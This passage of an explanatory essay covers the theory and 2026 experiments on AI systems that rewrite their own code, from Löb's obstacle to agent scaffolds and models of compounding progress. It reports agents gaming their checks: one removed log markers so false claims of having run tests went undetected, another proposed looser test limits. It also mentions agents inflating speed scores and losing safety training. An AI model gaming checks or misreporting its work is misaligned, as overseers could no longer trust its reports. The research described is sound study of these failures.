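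The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. For any statement S, a formal system can prove "if S is provable in this system, then S is true" only if it can already prove S. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, a proof system therefore can't show that its own proof of a statement would be reliable unless it can already prove that statement. If a system could show this for every statement, including "0 = 1", it could prove that 0 equals 1.

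Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied this problem, which became known as the Löbian obstacle, for AI systems that build very similar successors. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, showed that it affects Gödel machines. Such a machine can't justify turning itself into another Gödel machine with the same logic, and it even has trouble showing that a change is better than no change. It can't prove that its own logic is consistent. If the logic were inconsistent, the machine could "prove" anything and might happen to approve the best possible course of action, so it can't rule out that staying as it is would turn out best. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but the machine can't prove this.

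This makes one of Schmidhuber's examples less convincing. He suggests that it may be easy for the machine to prove that doubling the speed of part of its searcher is worthwhile. The machine can prove that the new part gives the same results in half the time. But the value of the saved time depends on how the machine uses it, which depends on proofs it has not found yet.

Builders might add an axiom that the successor's proofs are reliable. Fallenstein and Soares show how this can fail for a machine whose only goal is that somebody eventually presses a button. The machine reasons that if it does nothing now, its next version will either press the button or have proved that somebody will press it later. Either way the button gets pressed, so the machine sees no need to press it now. Every later version reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed.

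Researchers have proposed several partial solutions.

- **Weaker successors.** A machine can use a stronger logic than its successor and so prove that the successor's logic is sound. If it starts seven levels up, it can rewrite itself seven times.
- **Trust about fewer statements.** Fallenstein and Soares describe an endless series of logics, each of which can trust the next about a restricted class of statements. This class includes some claims about what happens up to any given time, such as "the AI has not destroyed the world by then". It permits any number of rewrites.
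- **Protected code.** Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, suggests restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite.
- **Different rules for knowledge.** *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent for agents that reason about themselves, and offers two that avoid the problem.

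Löb's theorem does not apply to reasoning with probabilities, which suggests a more general way around its limits. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) consider an agent that chooses its whole plan of action at once to maximise expected utility. They show that if outcomes depend only on its outward behaviour, the agent never strictly prefers a plan in which it rewrites itself, because another plan always produces the same behaviour without a rewrite. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent settles all its decisions in advance and never has to trust a later version whose choices it can't predict. That case is the one that matters for recursive self-improvement. Fallenstein and Soares also point out that an earlier probabilistic system could put off pressing the button forever, just like the proof-based ones.

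The obstacle is serious for anyone who wants a guarantee that a safety property will survive every future rewrite, but a system can still improve itself on weaker evidence. Like COMPOSER, *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) requires a statistical test for each change instead of a proof, but it also limits the risk over the whole series of changes. If each of 100 useless changes has a 5% chance of being accepted, five will get through on average. To keep the chance of any mistake below 5% overall, the builder could allow each change a risk of only 0.05%, which requires much more testing. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which appeared a few months earlier, also replaces proof with tests.

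### Problems with no fastest program

In 1967 the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program. For every program that solves such a problem, there is another that is far faster on all but a finite number of inputs, and Blum could make the gap as large as he liked. If the gap is logarithmic, for example, and the first program needs a million steps on some large input, the second needs about 20. On even larger inputs, a third program is far faster than the second, and so on without end.

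Blum's theorem does not provide a way to find the faster programs, so it does not show that a system could improve itself endlessly. As Hutter notes, no program can compute the series, and the programs in it get longer and longer. Blum also designed these problems for the proof, and nobody needs to solve them. Hutter's algorithm avoids the difficulty by considering only programs that come with a proof of correctness and a time bound.

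The theorem rules out a universal optimiser that turns every program into the fastest one for the same job, because some jobs have no fastest program. It does not prevent a system from improving a particular program, or show whether a useful problem such as sorting has a best method.

### Does self-analysis create information?

Another objection concerns how much a program can learn by studying itself. The measure of information here is Kolmogorov complexity, the shortest-program length that Legg and Hutter used to weight their environments. Suppose a computer runs a program for n steps with no outside input. To reproduce the final contents of its memory, one needs only the original program and the number n. So

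information after n steps ≤ information at the start + about log₂ n bits.

After a billion steps, the computer has gained at most about 30 bits. After 10^50 steps, far more than all the world's computers have ever performed, it has gained at most about 166 bits, enough to store about 20 characters of plain text. If knowledge is information in this sense, a machine that analyses what it knows without any new input will learn almost nothing.

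The mathematics is correct, but Kolmogorov's measure of information does not include computing time. By that measure, the seven-piece chess tables contain hardly any more information than the rules of chess and the short program that generated them. Yet the program took five months to produce answers that can now be looked up in an instant. Similarly, a large number determines its prime factors, but finding them may take longer than anyone can wait.

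AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced after AlphaGo Zero in 2017, is a more impressive example. It learned chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go in the same way, using a separate network for each game that began by playing almost at random. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest programs of the time, after about four hours of training. It played 44 million chess games in nine hours, and DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate them. In principle, anyone could reproduce the trained network exactly from the training program, the rules and a record of the random choices. If those choices came from a standard random-number generator, the record would be a single starting number. By Kolmogorov's measure, the superhuman network therefore contained barely more information than the untrained one.

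The information limit didn't prevent a very large gain in AlphaZero's ability, because the rules of chess determine everything about the game and AlphaZero needed only to work out their consequences by computation. Computation can't supply missing facts about the world. Edison couldn't have learned from any amount of self-play which material would last in a light bulb. A machine that analyses what it knows can find better algorithms and better proofs, since these follow from what it has, but for most other things it also needs measurements.

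*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi et al., 2026) defines information for an observer with limited computation. The observer wants the shortest total description of some data, consisting of a model that captures patterns in the data and a list of whatever the model fails to predict. The model must run within a fixed amount of time. The length of the model in this shortest description is the data's epiplexity, and the length of the list is its time-bounded entropy.

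Suppose the data are a million bits long, and the observer can choose between three models.

| Model | Length of the model | Bits left unpredicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Simple | 2,000 | 600,000 | 602,000 |
| Elaborate | 50,000 | 590,000 | 640,000 |

The simple model gives the shortest total, so the epiplexity is 2,000 bits. The elaborate model saves 10,000 bits of unpredicted data but takes 48,000 more bits to write down. If a slow program of 500 bits generated the data exactly, an observer with enough time to run it would use that program instead, and for that observer the epiplexity would be 500 bits and the entropy zero.

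In chess, for example, a player with unlimited time could work out a perfect move from the rules alone, without learned patterns, but a program that has one second per move needs many of them. Measured by epiplexity, self-play can create information that the program didn't have before, even though everything it produces follows from the rules. Intelligence and knowledge are then hard to separate completely, because how much there is to learn depends on how much the learner can compute. Finzi and colleagues caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a model has extracted and doesn't guarantee that the structure will be useful for a particular task.

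### A proven floor for matrix multiplication

Some tasks require a minimum number of steps, whatever machine does them. Mathematicians have proved few such minimums for important problems, but in 2026 AI produced one for matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the computing in a neural network.

The method taught in schools multiplies two n-by-n matrices in about n³ steps. According to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021), people assumed for centuries that no method could be faster. In 1969 Volker Strassen reportedly tried to prove that multiplying two-by-two matrices takes at least eight multiplications, but found a way to do it with seven. Applying his method repeatedly to smaller blocks of a large matrix lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. Later work lowered it to about 2.37. The exponent cannot be below 2, because the answer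 has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

An internal OpenAI model has proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. In October it showed that algorithms can get arbitrarily close to this exponent, and on 24 November OpenAI published the proof that none can go below it. The Russian report *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) gives the lower bound for n × n matrices as n^(9/4) ÷ 2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions.

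The proof uses a seemingly unrelated problem, checking a list for repeated items. According to Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, an exponent below 9/4 would make it possible to compress many list-checking networks into one. The combined network would be smaller than the minimum size needed for the task, so the exponent can't be that low.

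The table shows how many steps each exponent implies for matrices with a million rows and columns, ignoring constants.

| Exponent | Source | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | School method | 10^18 |
| 2.81 | Strassen, 1969 | 7 × 10^16 |
| 2.37 | Best method before October 2026 | 1.7 × 10^14 |
| 2.25 | Proven optimum | 3.2 × 10^13 |
| 2 | What many researchers expected | 10^12 |

Lowering the exponent from 2.37 to 2.25 reduces the number of steps by roughly a factor of five at this size. An exponent of 2 would have reduced it by a further factor of about 30, but no machine, however intelligent, will ever achieve that. Hutter also used matrix multiplication as an example. He observed that if a provably correct method with about n² log n steps existed, his algorithm would match it on large enough inputs. No such method exists, so his algorithm can't reach that speed either.

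This floor is far below what computers do in practice. NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* notes that the result will not make AI tools faster overnight. Methods with low exponents have such large constants that they are slower than simpler ones at any realistic size, and moving numbers in and out of memory also takes time. The floor also applies only to exact multiplication of arbitrary matrices. A system could run faster by using less precise numbers, skipping entries that are zero, or changing its design to need fewer multiplications, as Engram's lookup table does.

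According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, the computer scientists Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed that an intermediate step in the proof also bears on a problem from the early 1970s. By their analysis, the step shows that the number of logic gates needed to check a list for repeats grows faster than the length of the list. OpenAI had published the step without announcing it as a result. The model had worked out an important theorem and used it only to prove something else, which is a good example of a system holding knowledge without making full use of it.

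### An expected floor that proved false

A month earlier, AI had disproved a lower limit that most experts believed in on the number of steps needed to solve a problem. The problem, 3-SAT, asks whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each of the form "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying every choice takes 2^n attempts. The best methods until then needed about 1.307^n steps, which for 100 variables is about 4 × 10^11 instead of 10^30. But since 2005 researchers had improved the base, 1.307, only in the fourth decimal place or beyond.

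The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, holds that the base can't be brought arbitrarily close to 1. A stronger version holds, roughly, that when conditions can be any length, no method does much better than trying every choice. *An Invitation to "Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems"* (January 2026), a survey, still described the stronger version as well accepted. Hundreds of papers have relied on one of the two versions to argue that other problems are hard.

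On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that refutes both. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that it counts all the solutions exactly, for conditions of any fixed length, in subexponential time and with a modest amount of memory. Subexponential time eventually grows more slowly than any exponential, such as 1.01^n. The proof checker Lean verified a version with a slightly weaker time bound, and Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that this bound is still enough for the refutation. Anthropic's AI also refuted the hypothesis.

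The algorithm is not polynomial (its running time isn't bounded by a fixed power of n, such as n³), so whether P equals NP remains open. The other problems that were believed to be hard because of the hypothesis have not become easy either, but researchers have lost a reason to believe they are hard and will have to look for new arguments or new algorithms.

According to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions*, Paturi was surprised, while Williams, who had long doubted the hypothesis, felt vindicated. Many experts had been too pessimistic about 3-SAT and too optimistic about matrix multiplication. Decades without a faster algorithm are therefore fairly weak evidence that none exists, and a system searching for better algorithms should give up only when it has a proof that there isn't one.

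These results also limit how much the information objection matters in practice. The new algorithm for 3-SAT followed from existing mathematics, and finding it required no new measurement of the world. But finding it did not make either company's model better at discovering algorithms.

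## What have agents that rewrite their own code achieved?

A coding agent can also look for better algorithms for its own software, because everything in it except the language model is ordinary code. This code, called the scaffold, controls what input the model gets, which tools it can use, how often it retries and when it stops. Nearly all the experiments below change only the scaffold, not the model.

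The systems share a basic loop.

1. An agent reads its own code and, usually, the results of earlier versions.
2. It proposes a change and writes it, which produces a new version.
3. An evaluator tests the new version, typically on programming tasks with automatic checks.
4. The system keeps or drops the new version, picks a version to work on next, and starts again.

STOP (2023) applied this loop to a short program that used a language model to improve other programs and then itself. It came up with known search strategies such as genetic algorithms (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, 2026). Gödel Agent (2024) could rewrite its whole program while running. In SICA (2025), the agent that made the edits also took the tests, so getting better at programming made it better at editing itself. All three could change their own code but not the language model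 or the measure of success.

### An archive of earlier versions

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and others introduced in 2025, borrows from evolution by adding an archive of working versions to this loop. It keeps some versions that score worse than their parents, because a poor version may later lead to a good one.

In *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a version's chance of becoming the next parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has. Suppose the chance is proportional to the score divided by one more than the number of children. A version that scores 0.4 and has seven children gets a weight of 0.05, while one that scores 0.2 and has one child gets 0.1, so the weaker version is twice as likely to be the next parent. Favouring versions with fewer children stops the search from refining one family forever.

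The agent can edit its own prompts, tools and working procedure. The model, the tests and the rule for choosing parents stay fixed, as does a hand-written step that analyses the logs and selects what the agent should improve next.

The agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults to fix in public software projects. Its score on Polyglot, a set of 225 exercises in six programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7% after 80 rounds. It reached 38% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used to select versions, so some of the apparent progress on those tasks came from picking versions that happened to suit them. The useful changes were sensible engineering, such as better tools for viewing and editing files, and making several attempts before choosing one.

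The original team also tested two variants of the system, one without an archive and one in which the first version did all the editing. Both improved less than the full system. Fu and colleagues estimated that a SWE-bench run costs more than $22,000.

In a separate experiment, the team asked the system to fix a fault in its agents, which sometimes claimed to have run tests they had not run. The scoring function checked for these false claims using special markers in the agent's log. One version removed the markers, so the function found nothing wrong and gave it a top score, although the fault remained. EURISKO's parasitic heuristic had exploited its scoring system in much the same way.

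### Letting the improver rewrite itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent can get better at carrying out changes to its own code, because that is a programming task, but it can't improve the hand-written step that decides what to change. The problem is worse outside programming because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, an agent that learns to write better poetry has not learned anything about editing its own code.

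They therefore combine a task agent, which does the job, and a meta agent, which rewrites both agents, including itself, in one program they call a hyperagent. It can change anything in that program, but the language model, the tasks, the tests and, in the main experiments, the method of choosing parents stay fixed. The first version is deliberately crude, with a task agent that makes a single call to the model.

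Zhang and colleagues tried the system in four domains. In programming, it did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine, and its score on Polyglot rose from 8.4% to 26.7%. It also practised for 100 rounds on two other domains together: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing reward functions that train a simulated four-legged robot. The table shows results on separate test tasks, mostly medians of five runs.

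| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagent system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Same, with the first meta agent doing all the editing | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Same, without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Existing human-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

Both the archive and the editable meta agent seem to matter a good deal, but the zeros exaggerate how much. The starting agent scored zero on paper review because it didn't give its answers in the required format, not because the model couldn't judge papers. One agent's notes imply that half of the practice papers had been accepted, so an agent that guessed at random in the right format would score about 0.5. An agent that failed a quick early check in either domain also got zero for the remaining practice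 tasks in both. Some of the weaker versions may never have got the format right or passed the early check.

The lead over the hand-customised Darwin Gödel Machine could be due to chance. The clearest benefit was that nobody had to do the customising.

Zhang and colleagues held back a fourth domain, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems, to test whether the system had learned something general about improving agents. They took hyperagents developed on the paper and robot tasks, froze their meta agents, and gave each one 50 rounds to produce a good grader. The median score rose from 0 to 0.630. The gain was 0.620 when they transferred only the meta agent, 0.100 when they transferred only the task agent, and zero when they transferred neither. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from the meta agent, which is the procedure for making changes.

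This is the best evidence in the study that a system can learn to improve agents and use that skill elsewhere. But the starting grader also scored zero because of its format. The earlier experience gave systems a head start, but when the meta agent could keep changing for 200 rounds, those that began with a transferred hyperagent reached 0.640 and those that began from nothing reached 0.610, a difference that chance could explain. When the system started from a good grader that people had built, it raised accuracy on the full benchmark only from 56.1% to 60.1%.

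Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. The experiments support that caution.

### A research agent that overtook a human-built one

Most of these agents began as poor programs. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at the company Weco AI of whether such a loop can beat a good one. In the system, AIDE², an outer agent rewrites the code of an inner research agent. Each new version works on tasks in machine learning, heuristic algorithms and agent design within a fixed budget. It has access to one set of scores as it works, but AIDE² keeps or discards it based on a hidden set.

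In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system kept seven. The hidden grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. Of two further runs, one kept only two rewrites and the other only four. The final version matched or beat the human-built agent on four outside benchmarks, including weather forecasting, which was unlike any task used for selection.

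The original agent always refined its best solution so far and sent the model the full history of its work at most steps. The final version divides its effort between five strategies and sends a short summary instead. On two of the benchmarks, this made a typical prompt about 50 times shorter. Shorter prompts cost less, so the same budget can pay for more attempts. This gain in efficiency came from changing the algorithm around a frozen model.

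One surviving change was a rule meant to avoid solutions with suspiciously lucky scores, but when the researchers replayed it, they found that it had never altered a choice.

In the main run, the human-built agent did all the rewriting but was never rewritten itself. The two language models, the budgets and the selection rule also stayed fixed. To test whether an improved agent would be better at improving agents, Srikanth and colleagues put one in charge of the outer loop. After three runs of 50 rounds each, its average grade was 0.780, against 0.782 with the human-built agent in charge. They call the comparison inconclusive because three runs are too few to rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

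### Can a cheaper judge replace the tests?

Testing takes up most of the time and money in these loops. In Fu and colleagues' system, SIFT, writing a change cost about 12 cents, while testing the new version on 50 Polyglot tasks cost $6. SIFT therefore uses another language model to compare the code of two versions and pick the one that looks better. Each comparison costs about 4 cents, and a new version goes through at most ten. The agent can edit its own code but not the test code, and both language models stay fixed.

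SIFT combines the verdicts by giving every version a strength θ, chosen so that the verdicts fit the formula

P(i beats j) = θᵢ ÷ (θᵢ + θⱼ).

A version with a strength of 3 should beat one with a strength of 1 in three comparisons out of four. SIFT uses the resulting ranking, along with any test scores it has, to choose the next parent and which versions to test first. It can make further changes before a test finishes.

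SIFT scored 35.1% on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini as the coding model, and between 32.0% and 35.6% in three repeats. The Darwin Gödel Machine had scored 30.7%. Without the judge, SIFT scored 29.8%, so the judge seems to have added a few points.

A second experiment used Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 long tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The table shows the scores of the starting agent and three selected agents on the 50 tasks used during the search, and their average scores over three later runs of the whole benchmark.

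| Agent | Search tasks solved | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 14 of 50 | 29.2% |
| Judge's favourite | 18 of 50 | 36.7% |
| Highest scorer in the same search | 19 of 50 | 28.1% |
| Highest scorer in a search without a judge | 19 of 50 | 29.2% |

Choosing the agent with the highest score achieved nothing here. With dozens of candidates, the top score probably belongs to a lucky one, because an agent that can solve 30% of such tasks will solve from 9 to 21 of a random 50 about 95% of the time. According to the judge's reading of the code, the highest scorer's main new feature, a checker for its own work, was switched off by default and "likely does nothing on default runs".

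SIFT compares only one search with a judge to one without, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. It shows that reading code can be a good substitute for some testing. But because the judge was a stronger model than the one doing the tasks, it isn't strong evidence that an agent can judge itself.

A model that chooses which code changes to test can also learn from the results. In *RSI-Anything* (Cui, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a trained predictor picks which of four proposed code repairs to run. With the coding model fixed and about the same amount of testing, the success rate rose from 26.3% with an ordinary checker to 29.2% with the predictor, and to 31.2% after the predictor had trained on the results of earlier repairs. The rules for scoring and accepting changes stayed fixed throughout.

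### Improvement without any scores

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a system whose self-improvement loop uses no task scores. The team includes Jürgen Schmidhuber, who devised the original Gödel machine.

1. It examines the agent's code for specific limitations and proposes seven improvements.
2. It builds each improvement separately, starting from the same parent.
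3. Automatic checks discard versions that don't compile, lack a required part or change forbidden files.
4. The model reads the surviving versions, works out which changes fit together and which conflict, and writes one new version that combines a compatible set.
5. The new version replaces the parent if it passes stricter checks, including a short trial of its tools and main procedure.

In one case, one proposed change let the agent read a command's whole output, another reported whether the command had failed, and the combined version did both. The agent's source code can change, while the model, the checks and the procedure for combining changes stay fixed.

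Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates a parent by how well its descendants perform. The two Gödel machines selected versions by their scores on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder variant of SWE-bench. None of the systems used the other two benchmarks to make its changes. The table gives success rates, in per cent, when the systems used the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

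| Version | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 |
| ELITE, picking the best-scoring child instead of combining | 91.7 | 70.0 | 62.0 |
| ELITE, without the automatic checks | 59.4 | 51.3 | 45.3 |

The systems that selected by score did best on the tasks they used for selection, but made almost no progress elsewhere. ELITE did nearly as well on those tasks and better on the others. It took about five hours and $8, against 43 hours and $45 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. (The cost of testing had evidently fallen a long way from $22,000, thanks to a cheap model and a small set of tasks, which weakens the case for avoiding it.)

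Part of the gain on SWE-bench Pro must have been easy to get, because almost any reasonable repair fixed most of what was wrong with the starting agent. When Ren and colleagues later tested the first seven proposals from one run separately, six scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, and the seventh scored only 3.3%. Two of the five updates that ELITE accepted in that run lowered the score, so passing the checks doesn't guarantee progress. With a different model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE's average over the three benchmarks was only about one point above that of the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

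ELITE also needs evaluation in the wider sense. It can do without a measure of how good a change is, but it still has to check whether the program works at all. Without its automatic checks, it ended up worse than it started.

### How much comes from self-analysis?

A system could in principle improve by changing its code at random and keeping whatever scored well, as EURISKO partly did. A system could also study its code and records, find the cause of a failure and correct it. The ablations help to show how much each method contributes, though most are based on one or a few runs.

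AIDE² clearly relies heavily on selection. Its outer agent read the code and grades of earlier versions before each proposal, but 92 of the 99 proposals failed to beat the best version so far, and the system needed the hidden scores to find the ones that did.

ELITE gives the best evidence that analysis helps an agent improve its own code, because it chose which changes to keep without using a score. Its average score on the three benchmarks rose from 62.7% to 76.1%. Without the step that looks for specific limitations, the average was 71.0%, and with one proposal per round instead of seven, it was 69.9%. Looking for limitations therefore helped, but so did having several proposals to compare.

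The hyperagents turned their own results into written lessons. One recorded in a file which versions had been too harsh on papers and which had the best balance. It also noted that a later change had overcorrected, since the agent now accepted 94% of papers, and wrote a plan to combine the strengths of two earlier versions. This is close to a system improving its own algorithms by analysing what it knows. Zhang and colleagues believe such records explain why the meta agent's skill carried over to mathematics grading, but they didn't test this by removing the records.

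Analysis on its own seems to stop yielding much that is new. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment, Mirror Loop, in which models criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds with no outside information. The amount that changed from round to round fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded what they had. A single external check in the third round increased the amount of change again. In another study that the survey covers, instructions written by people for particular kinds of task raised agents' pass rates by 16.2 points, while those written by language models brought no measurable gain.

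The model's proposals are probably much better than random edits because it has learned from human code, which includes solutions to problems like long prompts and unreliable tools. On this view, the loop turns general knowledge in the weights into a specific procedure in the scaffold, and the tests filter out the many cases where that knowledge doesn't apply. None of these experiments isolates the effect of that knowledge, which would require comparing models that program equally well but know different amounts about agents.

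### Must the gains level off?

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) argue in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* that an agent with a frozen model must eventually stop improving. They compare the agent to a craftsman who gets better tools, which extend what his hands can do but don't make them more skilful.

Suppose quality starts at V₀, can never exceed a ceiling B, and rises by ηₜ in round t. Then

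η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀.

If quality starts at 0.6 and the ceiling is 1, all future gains total at most 0.4. At most 40 rounds can bring a gain of 0.01 or more, so the gains have to shrink towards zero. They can stay above some fixed minimum only if the ceiling keeps rising, which requires the set of changes the agent can reach to keep growing.

The arithmetic is certain, but the conclusion about real agents depends on two assumptions that Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues state. One is that rewriting the scaffold can let an agent solve new tasks without any change to the model. This is plausible, since a frozen model in the systems above solved about twice as many Polyglot tasks with a better scaffold. But the better scaffold might only have made the agent more reliable on tasks it could already solve with luck.

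The other assumption is that there is a limit to what a frozen model can achieve, whatever scaffold surrounds it. This is reasonable for a fixed budget of time and money but doubtful without one, because a model that can write and run programs could set up something like Hutter's exhaustive search and let it run for as long as needed. It could also write a program that trains a better model, though whether the original system would still count as frozen is a matter of definition.

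A benchmark score capped at 100% will level off even if the agent goes on to do the same tasks in half the time or could do much harder ones. A plateau in the score is therefore weak evidence that the agent's ability has reached a limit.

Their data do show gains levelling off. Two Claude models got four rounds each to fix 55 software faults, and the average gain per round after the first fell from 0.156 to 0.029 for the stronger model and from 0.097 to 0.033 for the weaker one. But solved tasks couldn't improve further, and the remaining ones were harder. In 401 sessions of AI-assisted work at a software company, each commit also tended to change less code than the one before. A similar pattern appeared in 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools, so it may only reflect how people and machines finish a piece of work. In both data sets, the agents were revising other software,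 not their own scaffolds.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose a better experiment but have not run it. Researchers would give one fixed model progressively richer scaffolds, the last of which would let the agent write and keep tools. At each stage, they would count the tasks the agent solves at least once in many attempts. If that number never rises, the scaffolds only make the agent more reliable. If it keeps rising during a run with the last scaffold, the agent is itself expanding the range of tasks it can solve.

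Developers mostly reassess a model's dangers after new training, but a better scaffold (the code around the model) can make an agent more capable between assessments.

### Unwanted changes

An agent that keeps changing itself can also get worse in unintended ways. Shuai Shao and colleagues called this "misevolution" in their 2025 paper *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They found that agents could lose some of their safety training as they accumulated memories, and could introduce security flaws when they made and reused their own tools. In one example, which involves no attacker, a customer-service agent sensibly infers from past ratings that refunds please customers, but then pursues the wrong goal by offering refunds that nobody asked for.

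Chen and colleagues explain that a bad rule in an agent's memory or code is more serious than a bad answer because it affects every later task, not just the current one. If agents share a library of skills, the rule can also spread to other agents.

Changes that weaken the tests are a particular danger because the loop rewards them. During work on SIFT, the model that diagnosed failures sometimes proposed longer time limits or more retries in the test software, which would have raised scores without improving the agent. Fu and colleagues blocked such changes by listing which files the agent could edit. Zhang and colleagues kept their final test tasks away from the agents and ran all generated code in isolated environments, but they note that these measures don't stop an agent from gaming the tasks it practises on.

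Drift can also improve an agent's behaviour. Srikanth and colleagues checked how often their agents found ways to raise a speed score on small pieces of code without making the full program faster. The rate fell from 55% for the first version to 32% for the last, although the system had never selected for this. The human-built agent did it 39% of the time. The test had only 38 cases, and the researchers don't know which rewrite was responsible. Selecting agents by hidden scores may have helped, since a trick that raises only the visible scores doesn't improve an agent's chance of being selected.

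The final version had also repaired a scoring script that marked every test case as failed whenever one crashed. The repair was useful, but it changed part of the agent's own evaluation. A loop that allows such changes needs some way to distinguish good ones from bad ones.

### How few systems close the whole loop

The July 2026 survey by Chen and colleagues indicates how common these experiments are. Of its 1,250 papers, 393 concern systems that improve while in use, including agents that edit their scaffolds. Another 340 are about models that train on their own output, 318 about evaluators, and 139 about automated research. The remaining 60 cover theory, limits and safety.

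In nearly all of these systems, people chose the goal and the evaluator and could review the results. Very few systems generate, check and adopt their own changes without human review, and even fewer also rewrite their own standard of success. Chen and colleagues found that improvement tends to be strongest where the evaluator is most reliable. Proof checkers are the most reliable, followed by program tests, judgements by other models, and a model's confidence in its own answers. The researchers describe this as a pattern in the literature, not a measured law. Their survey samples only public papers, so it can't show what AI companies do privately.

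The closest case it found to a complete loop is A-Evolve-Training, which ran the post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model for several weeks without human intervention. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry scored 0.87. Partway through, its internal score kept reaching new highs while its external score stayed flat. The system detected this and began to treat a high internal score as a warning sign. This is the opposite of what the Darwin Gödel Machine did with its markers. However, A-Evolve-Training had the external score for comparison, and people had chosen its goal and the range of changes it could try.

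## Does each improvement make the next one easier?

A-Evolve-Training ran several weeks of post-training by itself, but this doesn't show whether the resulting model could do the next round with less work. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) treats such a reduction in work as the mark of recursive self-improvement, provided the reductions continue across a series of systems.

Progress can keep up its pace, or even speed up, while each improvement gets harder. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues showed that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as much research effort in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. There were about twenty doublings in that time, so each took on average roughly 15% more work than the one before. Chips kept improving at a fairly steady rate because companies kept adding researchers. Whether AI progress speeds up likewise depends on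 how fast the research gets harder and how fast research capacity grows.

### When gains compound

Economists describe this with a short formula. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, which doubles when the same result takes half the computing, and let L be research labour. Then

growth rate of A = A^(−β) · L^λ.

The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the software improves. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help, and it is below 1 if they often duplicate one another's work. The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to research, roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. To keep growth steady, research labour must increase by a factor of 2^(1/r) each time efficiency doubles. For chips that factor was about 1.15, so r was about 5.

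More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, though it doesn't add human ones. If each AI researcher needs half as much computing power, the chips can run twice as many. If AI does all the research, L rises in proportion to A and the growth rate is A^(λ−β), so growth speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

If β = 1 and r = 1.2, research labour has to grow by a factor of 1.78 per doubling of efficiency to keep the pace steady. It actually doubles, so each doubling of efficiency takes about 13% less time than the last. If r is 0.8 instead, labour would have to grow by a factor of 2.38, but it still only doubles, so each doubling of efficiency takes about 15% longer than the last. The table shows how this adds up if the first doubling takes a year. Its last row is explained below.

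| Case | 1st doubling | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1.2 | 12 months | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| r = 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| r = 0.8 | 12 months | 14 | 21 | 42 |
| r = 1.2, with a fixed supply of chips for experiments | 12 months | 16 | 36 | 146 |

Taken literally, the r = 1.2 case produces infinitely many doublings in under eight years. No real system could do that, because some tasks have a proven minimum number of steps. So r must fall at some point, though the model can't show when. Five or six doublings before growth fades would still be a very large change.

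### A fixed supply of chips

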